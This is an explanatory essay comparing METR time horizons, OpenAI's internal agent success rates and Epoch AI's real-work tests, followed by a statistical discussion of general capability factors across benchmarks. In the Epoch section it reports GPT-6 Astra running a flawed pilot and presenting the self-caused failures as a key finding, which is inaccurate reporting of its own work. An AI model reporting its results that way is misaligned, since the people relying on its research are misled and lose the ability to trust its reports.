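Research problems seldom come with working code and a number to improve, as AutoLab's do. In November 2026, three organisations published evidence on how far success at well-defined tasks carries over to ordinary research. On the 17th, Epoch AI reported that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of employees on any task drawn from its own work. The next day, OpenAI estimated that its agents complete nearly half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On the 20th, the evaluation group METR reported that public models can handle tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The three organisations used different tasks, judges and standards, so their results do not necessarily contradict each other.

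### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, using 170 tasks, most of them in software. The easiest take people a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One 56-minute task is to infer from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing share trades run 30 times as fast.

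Kwa and colleagues first timed people who knew the field but not the particular project. They then ran 13 models on the tasks and fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures. If a person needs time $t$, the model's chance of success is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is exactly one half.

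The 80% horizon is shorter because a model succeeds more often on shorter tasks. Setting $p$ to 0.8 gives

$$t_{80} = h\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.86. A model with a one-hour horizon, close to that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, would then do as follows:

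| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 91% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

A one-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean the model can reliably do an hour's work. If the same curve held for very short tasks, the 99% horizon would be about 17 seconds. The horizon also isn't the time the model itself takes, which may be much shorter.

The measured 80% horizon is roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon. It would be about a third if the only obstacle were a constant risk of a fatal mistake in each minute of work. One likely reason for the difference is that tasks of the same length vary in other ways that affect a model's success. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on the messier tasks even after the researchers adjusted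 for length, but performance on those tasks improved about as fast as on the others.

A task's measured length depends on who does it. When METR timed people on a few repairs to its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, so the same repair could count as a one-hour or a ten-hour task.

### From one hour to 27

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested late-2026 models on new, harder tasks. The highest horizon for a public model was 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025, which is about threefold growth a year. On coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

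This success is one reason measurement is getting harder. To locate a 50% point, researchers need tasks that a model fails about as often as it completes them. Once the model completes nearly everything, the estimate depends on a few very long tasks. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 got a horizon of about 12 hours on the older task set in March, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and decided after the Opus result that this was much too cautious. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the original guess, although the tasks had changed by then.

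Long tasks also need human completion times, which are expensive to measure. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, has 228 tasks, including 31 rated at eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. By comparison, all the human attempts in the 2025 study took a total of 2,529 hours.

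*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) adds uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans to the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable. If METR's testers were all unusually fast or slow, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

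METR also measures how long tasks take people using only successful attempts. In the largest group of tasks in the 2025 study, 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. Taking the failures into account raises the horizons by 28–47%, because successful times alone understate how hard a task is when half the people who try it fail.

The doubling time is less stable when the tasks change. METR's January update shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, mostly because METR added, removed and corrected tasks. ErnestScribbler also could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, that would distort the trend as well as the level.

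In the other reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Across 26 models, tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 were almost equally hard. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours. Because GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour, the growth in horizons in 2023 and 2024 looks more impressive than it was. Growth since then isn't exaggerated in this way, because the usual assumption holds fairly well outside the 2-to-30-minute range.

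All of this covers only work that a program can score, so the November update added some that a program can't. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers rated none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but there is no equivalent of the 27-hour figure for these tasks.

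### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often agents succeed when researchers use them for their own work. In October, agents completed unaided 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

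These tasks are the ones that OpenAI staff chose to give to an agent, not a random sample of all the company's research. OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* post (September 2026), which covers January to July, describes how the company judged such tasks. An AI classifier, itself an agent, examined the sessions for evidence of the outcome. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with an uncertain outcome.

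Leaving out uncertain cases can change the reported success rate a lot. If agents receive 100 tasks, the classifier can't determine the outcome of 30, and 32 of the other 70 succeeded, the reported rate is 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The tasks with unclear outcomes are probably not typical either, since a passing test can confirm a bug fix, while an opinion about which experiment to run next may leave nothing to check.

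Changes in the mix of tasks can make agents' improvement look smaller or larger than it is. If researchers give agents harder work as they improve, the success rate understates the improvement. The rate can also rise because agents are given more easy work. If agents only monitored runs, at 79% success, or wrote serving code, at 25%, raising the share of monitoring from zero to 39% would lift the average from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. The real shift must have been more complicated, but the September post reports that monitoring was one of the fastest-growing uses. Grouping tasks by how long they take a human doesn't remove the problem, since three hours of watching a training run can be much easier than three hours of programming.

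The median researcher's daily AI use also grew, from a little over $600 at list prices in mid-August to $2,400 in the November data. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the highest spending at $23,000 a day. Some of that money will have paid for more tasks rather than more effort on each one.

In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with a 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks, because that figure counts only tasks completed without help, while the intern works under direction. In the six months before the September post, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

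### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI ran a stricter test using tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. It graded the results by hand against the criteria it would apply to an employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the full standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. However, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when they analysed a data centre.

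*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an October summary of the same project, gives examples of what went wrong with the previous generation of models. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Claude Fable 5.1, asked for a chart in Epoch's style and given many examples, included so much information that the chart was hard to read. Models could suggest promising research directions but had more trouble turning them into workable experiments.

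The November models had related faults in research tasks, where they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This could make the other faults harder to fix with a harness that asks the model to check and revise its work, because the model may find nothing to revise.

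An average of 65% does not mean that a model can do 65% of the job. Hong and colleagues point out that the criteria a model meets may be the easier ones, and that Epoch would reject or send back every one of these results if an employee had submitted it. A model can also have a high average and still rarely meet every criterion. If a task had 20 criteria and a model had an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all 20 only about 2% of the time. To meet all 20 half the time, it would need about a 97% chance on each. Real criteria aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative.

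The absence of any passes is also partly due to Epoch removing tasks that models can do well enough. For example, it removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart in one try most of the time, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. The result is still informative about the remaining tasks, but it isn't an estimate of how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

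The 17-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 is striking because the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Models that tie on an average can have different strengths, as Lee found with the previous pair in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, and set a record in mathematics, but trailed 164 to 167 in software engineering. Those two models had tied at 65% in Epoch's October test of real work. The new gap comes from a small set of tasks at one employer, so it is better evidence that the index misses something than of how large the gap would be elsewhere.

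### Why the three results differ

The table compares the three tests. The METR column covers only the tasks used to estimate METR's time horizons, and the entry for OpenAI's judge comes from the September description.

| | METR | OpenAI | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Written for testing | Requests that staff gave to agents | Regular work of its staff |
| Context needed | Little beyond the instructions | The company's own projects | Gathered from files and past examples |
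| Judge | A scoring program | An AI classifier | People |
| Standard | A fixed threshold | Success without human help | Everything expected of an employee |

The pilot experiment shows how much the judge matters. A scoring program could have checked that GPT-6 Astra's experiment ran, that its results were in the right format and that its averages were correct. The experiment might well have passed, because the fault was in the interpretation. A researcher would notice that a fifth of the runs had failed only because they ran out of tokens, and would reject the finding. Someone could add a test for this to the program, but only after thinking of the mistake.

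Checkable tasks are also the easiest for developers to train on, because a scoring program can supply the reward for reinforcement learning. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. Benchmarks of office work also favor checkable tasks to some extent. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three of them in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* and found the tasks realistic but so self-contained that high scores would not mean AI could fully automate a profession.

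In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is enormous and growing. Naam used Epoch's index to extrapolate METR's time horizons, and estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models on 1 September. That is 133 times the horizon Naam calculates from OpenAI's internal data, which would be about 12 minutes.

Much of that ratio comes from the extrapolation. METR's highest measured horizon in November was 27 hours at 50% success. If the 80% horizon is still about five times shorter, it is between five and six hours, and the ratio falls from 133 to about 27. An 80% threshold is also hard to reach on real requests because some may turn out to be impossible, whereas people had completed every one of METR's original tasks at least once. If 15% of requests are impossible, the agent has to complete 94% of the others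 to reach 80%.

At 50% success the gap is smaller. OpenAI's 46% on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two and a half hours, about a tenth of METR's figure. Familiarity with the project might explain this whole difference. METR's times come from skilled people who are new to the project, while OpenAI's estimates may refer to researchers who know their own code. In METR's comparison, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its staff, so two and a half hours of those researchers' time could equal 12 to 45 hours of a newcomer's. This explanation is uncertain because OpenAI defines the length only as the time "a human" would take, and METR's comparison used few tasks. But because it is possible, the ratio of the two horizons is not a reliable measure of the gap between benchmarks and real research work.

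Naam's main conclusion still holds after these adjustments, but in a weaker form. A 27-hour horizon on METR's tasks is weaker evidence about ordinary research than about work that someone has already specified, separated from the rest of the project and provided with a test of success. It does not mean that a laboratory can give an agent three days of ordinary research and expect a usable result half the time.

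OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored below 8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, had success on open problems in mathematics. A correct solution to an open problem is original research, but the problem already has a precise statement, experts or a proof checker can verify the answer, and mathematicians have already decided that it is worth solving. A list of solved problems also leaves out failed attempts, so it can't provide a success rate to compare with OpenAI's 46%.

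Results from freelance work fit the same pattern, with models scoring much lower on work that people judge than on checkable work. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects, and people judge whether an AI's work would be at least as good for a client as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 met that standard on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark came out, though the newer models also had better harnesses.

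The work that remains for people may be harder to benchmark. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, expects that AI will eventually take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, and that people will keep the work in between, which is essential but hard to formalise. OpenAI's September data are consistent with this so far, since high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what its agents wrote. But that share reflects what researchers chose to delegate, and they may delegate more planning if agents get better at it. METR's evaluation-design task is a more direct test, because the researchers who rated the designs do that work themselves.

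## Specialised tests and general capability scores

Models that tie on Epoch AI's index of general capability can differ at real work, as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 did. But if a model's general capability predicts its score on a planning test, the test adds little information about planning, even when its tasks require a plan.

Scores on very different benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) also found strong positive correlations across 14 benchmarks and 39 models from 2019 to 2025. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people's test results in 1904 and attributed it to a general factor, though the correlations alone don't show what causes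 them. Krakauer points out that "general intelligence" in this tradition refers to the correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has.

### Fitting one number to each model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a single ability per model to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. If model $m$ has ability $C_m$, its predicted score on benchmark $b$ is

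$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly scores rise with ability. Epoch AI notes that a steep slope suggests a benchmark will saturate soon, while a shallow one separates models over a wider range.

Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the scale needs a fixed point. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 has an estimated ability of 1.60, so its predicted score on WinoGrande is

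$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.60}} \approx 0.83$$

The table compares WinoGrande with an invented benchmark that has a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4.

| Model | Estimated ability | Predicted WinoGrande score | Predicted score on the invented benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 83% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 85% | 5% |
| o3 (high effort) | 2.51 | 92% | 51% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 2.65 | 93% | 65% |

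The two strongest models score almost the same on WinoGrande, as do the two weakest on the invented benchmark. When enough models have scores on both kinds of test, the fit can put them all on one scale. The formula is crude at low scores because it can predict a score of zero on WinoGrande, where guessing between the two options would score about 50%.

On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions account for an average of 81% of the variation between models. The estimated abilities also account for 85% of the variation in the logarithms of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. Epoch AI now applies the method to 41 benchmarks to calculate its index.

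### Where a common factor can come from

A good fit doesn't establish that models have a single underlying ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts two explanations for the fit. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it raises every score. In a "contingent" world, developers must work on each ability separately, and they do so because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds.

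Release dates can produce a common factor too. Suppose a model's planning score is $t + u$ and its translation score is $t + v$, where $t$ rises with the release date and $u$ and $v$ are unrelated skills that vary equally. The correlation between the scores is

$$r = \frac{\text{var}(t)}{\text{var}(t) + \text{var}(u)}$$

Scores on tests of two unrelated skills can be correlated if newer models do better on both. If release date contributes four times as much variance to each score as the skill does, the correlation is 0.8 across all the models but zero among models released on the same day. Epoch AI gives the spread of release dates as one reason for some of the high correlations it found, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

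Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, measured the effect of release dates using a leaderboard snapshot from July 2026. The main analysis covered 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, counting different reasoning settings of the same model separately. Zhu extracted factors, which are unobserved quantities that account for the correlations between scores. The largest factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks share, and release date accounted for about half of the differences between models on that factor.

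When Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark, the largest factor's share fell to 59.6%. The size of the drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −5 to 33 percentage points. A large common factor remained, which dates alone can't explain. Removing the trend also removes real progress, because newer models are often better at everything.

The choice of tests also affects which factors a study finds. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so its general factor may lean the same way. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a study that found three factors in language models with another that found one. It argues that psychologists needed decades to assemble tests diverse enough to reveal the structure of human abilities, and that AI may need a different set of tests.

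Developers might also raise many scores at once by preparing for popular benchmarks. To check for this, Ho and colleagues estimated each model's ability separately from benchmarks that leading developers report and those they don't. Estimated ability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, or about a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence against heavy tuning to particular tests. It doesn't rule out broad training on many kinds of task, which would raise scores on both sets.

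### Separating ability from size

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis released in February 2026, Kearns argues that the usual general factor is largely a stand-in for model size. The data cover 4,395 openly available models and 19 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, including counting objects, detecting sarcasm and tracking items as they change places.

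A plain factor model, the kind psychologists use for people, treats a model's scores $x$ as

$$x = Lf + e$$

where $f$ contains the model's abilities, $L$ records how strongly each task depends on each ability, and $e$ is the error specific to each task. Nothing in the equation represents size. People have no comparable design setting, but larger language models do better on most tasks, so the fit can mistake the effect of size for an ability. Kearns's plain model found one factor with 72% of the shared variation, and size accounted for 47% of the differences between models on that factor.

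Scaling laws predict benchmark scores from a model's size or training computation. A newer version, by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, replaces size with principal components, which are weighted sums of benchmark scores chosen to capture as much variation as possible. This amounts to setting $e$ to zero, so if a model loses marks on one task because it misreads the answer format, the method treats the loss as lower ability.

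Kearns's combined model keeps the error term and lets size influence the abilities:

$$f = w \log n + u, \qquad x' = Lf + e$$

Here $n$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), $w$ is the effect of size on each ability, and $u$ is the part of each ability that size doesn't explain. The transformed score $x'$ corrects for guessing and for the way scores flatten near their minimum and maximum. Fitting this statistical model gives three main factors, which account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first relates mostly to counting and simple parsing, the second to tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the third to following several steps.

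The transformation may matter more than the size term. When Kearns transformed the scores but left size out, the model produced nearly the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. This weakens the claim that including size reveals the dominant factor to be an illusion. Removing the effect of size directly from the scores also left the tasks moderately correlated, with the average correlation falling only from 0.64 to 0.48.

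To compare the methods, Kearns withheld one task at a time, fitted each method to the lowest 80% of scores on that task, and predicted the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for the combined model, 1.473 for the principal components and 3.561 for size alone. Scores on other tasks are much more useful than size for predicting scores on a new task.

The combined model's advantage over principal components is not statistically significant. It had lower error on 12 of the 19 tasks, but about 70% of the average gap comes from a single task about sequences of events. Without that task, the combined model's error is 0.89 and that of principal components is 0.99. Kearns also used only multiple-choice puzzles and models that predate current agents, so the three factors may not apply to planning or long research tasks.

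### What the general score leaves over

In the scores behind Epoch AI's index, the first principal component, which represents general capability, captured about half the variation. Epoch AI then looked for patterns in the remaining differences between models. The second component was only borderline significant compared with random data. It gave positive weights to computer-use and office tasks, and negative weights to video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". It takes the pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

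*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) presents the strongest case that benchmarks' special labels add little. The researchers collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which covered 23% of the possible scores. Using two numbers per model, they predicted hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points. Scores on five benchmarks predicted the rest with a median error of 3.9 points, although the researchers chose those five using the same data. When they used only earlier data to make predictions for 27 newer models from five scores each, the median error was 4.8 points. The five best predictors were the first version of ARC-AGI and tests of science questions, academic knowledge, general knowledge and contest programming, none of which is an agent benchmark.

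Their second number separates coding and long documents from web search by agents and competition mathematics. Claude models again cluster at one end, but web search by agents falls on the same side as mathematics, whereas Epoch AI found computer-use tasks on the opposite side from mathematics. The leftover pattern therefore depends on which benchmarks and models are analysed, and neither study found a component that corresponds closely to planning or composition. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) similarly found that most abilities in school and university subjects stayed close to the general one, but a few ranked the models differently.

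The opposing view is that the remainder matters most to people who use the models. A prediction error of four points is small compared with the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but it is larger than many gaps between leading models. In Zhu's data, a single general index predicts benchmarks of professional and agentic work with a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations. If scores on such a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points, two models with the same index would typically differ by about 13 points:

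$$0.47 \times 20 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 13$$

A company choosing between two models of similar general ability needs to know about those 13 points, and an average hides them.

These views are compatible. The general score explains most of the differences among models released over several years, but what it leaves unexplained can account for most of the differences between close competitors. Part of that unexplained difference is always noise. For example, the older Claude Opus 5 earned more than Opus 5.5 in Vending-Bench 2, but the gap could easily have been luck. A specialised benchmark therefore needs evidence that the differences it finds beyond the general score appear again on other tasks.

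Zeng and Papailiopoulos also don't suggest abandoning benchmarks whose scores are predictable. Running one can still show where a model fails, whether its training data included the answers, and how it performs on new kinds of data.

### How to test a specialised benchmark

To be useful as a specialised test, a planning benchmark should predict performance on new planning tasks better than a general capability score does. The new tasks should come from different authors and use a different format, and the general score should exclude both the benchmark and the new tasks.

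*Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) applies a simple version of this test to creativity. It reports the ordinary correlation between a creativity test and a measure of creative achievement, then the correlation with only the part of that achievement that general capability leaves unexplained. The second figure is necessary because creative-writing ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. If $X$ is the specialised test, $Y$ the new tasks and $g$ the general score, the added correlation is

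$$r_{\text{added}} = \frac{r_{XY} - r_{Xg}\,r_{Yg}}{\sqrt{1 - r_{Yg}^2}}$$

Suppose a planning benchmark has a correlation of 0.80 with new planning tasks, and the general score has a correlation of 0.90 with the benchmark and 0.85 with the new tasks. The benchmark's added correlation is then only 0.07. If the benchmark's correlation with the new tasks were 0.90 instead, the added correlation would be 0.26.

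Another approach is to split the scores into parts. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes a bifactor model, in which every answer depends on a general ability and on a separate factor specific to the benchmark. This measures how much of the variation in a benchmark's scores comes from its specific factor, but that factor could reflect an awkward answer format as easily as an ability to plan. Distinguishing the two requires tasks from another source.

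### Results for professional work, research and planning

According to Zhu, Wan and colleagues came close to running this test in 2026. They built benchmarks for particular occupations and checked whether these predict scores on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, better than generic benchmarks do. The occupational benchmarks did at least as well in most comparisons. However, the study covered ten models, so an observed correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true value from about 0.34 to 0.95. It also compared each occupational benchmark with individual generic ones instead of a combined index, which would probably be harder to beat.

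Zhu used a combined index. The four benchmarks of interest were GDPval, Terminal-Bench v2.1 (command-line tasks), τ³-Banking (banking procedures) and τ²-Bench (other tasks that require tools). Zhu hid the scores on one benchmark at a time and predicted them from those on the other eleven.

| Information used for the prediction | Typical error, in standard deviations | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
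| Release timing and scale | 0.741 | 46% |
| One general index | 0.474 | 77% |
| Three factors | 0.433 | 81% |

Using three factors instead of the general index reduced the squared error by about a sixth. The improvement was statistically significant overall and for every benchmark except τ²-Bench. But it held only with linear prediction methods, which fitted the data best, and reversed with methods based on decision trees.

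The improvement also wasn't specific to professional work. With linear methods, three factors helped slightly more on the other eight benchmarks, which include science questions and instruction following. When Zhu checked whether the four professional benchmarks form a factor of their own, the standard statistical rule retained only one factor for all twelve. Zhu concludes that the scores contain more structure than one index captures, but the professional benchmarks don't measure a clearly separate ability. Some of the improvement may come from closely related benchmarks, since the data include a second Terminal-Bench and two tests from the τ family. Hiding all four professional benchmarks at once would remove much of that help, but Zhu didn't test this.

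For research agents, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) attributes 45.2% of the explained variation in performance to the underlying model's knowledge and reasoning ability, more than to any other component. Higher reasoning ability predicted better results in every research setting. The rest of the explained variation came from differences between settings and tasks. Some tasks are harder for every model, so these differences don't imply that models have separate research skills.

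*APTBench* (2025) reports that agent benchmarks separate models more clearly than general ones do. Difficulty could explain this without a separate agent ability, because under Ho and colleagues' formula a benchmark close to the models' level spreads out their scores more than an easy one does. The wider spread may also come partly from instruction-following training, since the study compared general benchmark scores from before that training with agent benchmark scores from after it.

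Huang and colleagues compared statistical models of results on ACPBench Hard, a classical planning benchmark. Their preferred model, which assumes two abilities, correctly predicted 86.1% of held-back answers, compared with 84.7% for a model with one. A two-ability model that let one ability compensate for the other did no better than the one-ability model. The preferred model's gain is small, but it supports reporting judgements about immediate and eventual consequences separately. The analysis included only planning tests, so it can't show that either ability is specific to planning.

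A full test for planning would also need more models than most specialised benchmarks have. Researchers need scores for about 85 models to have an 80% chance of detecting an added correlation of 0.3, and about 30 to have the same chance of detecting one of 0.5. The original ACPBench Hard study covered 15 models and AutoLab's covered 17. Game Arena has 39, all of which have played several games, so researchers could already check whether success in some games predicts success in others after accounting for general ability.
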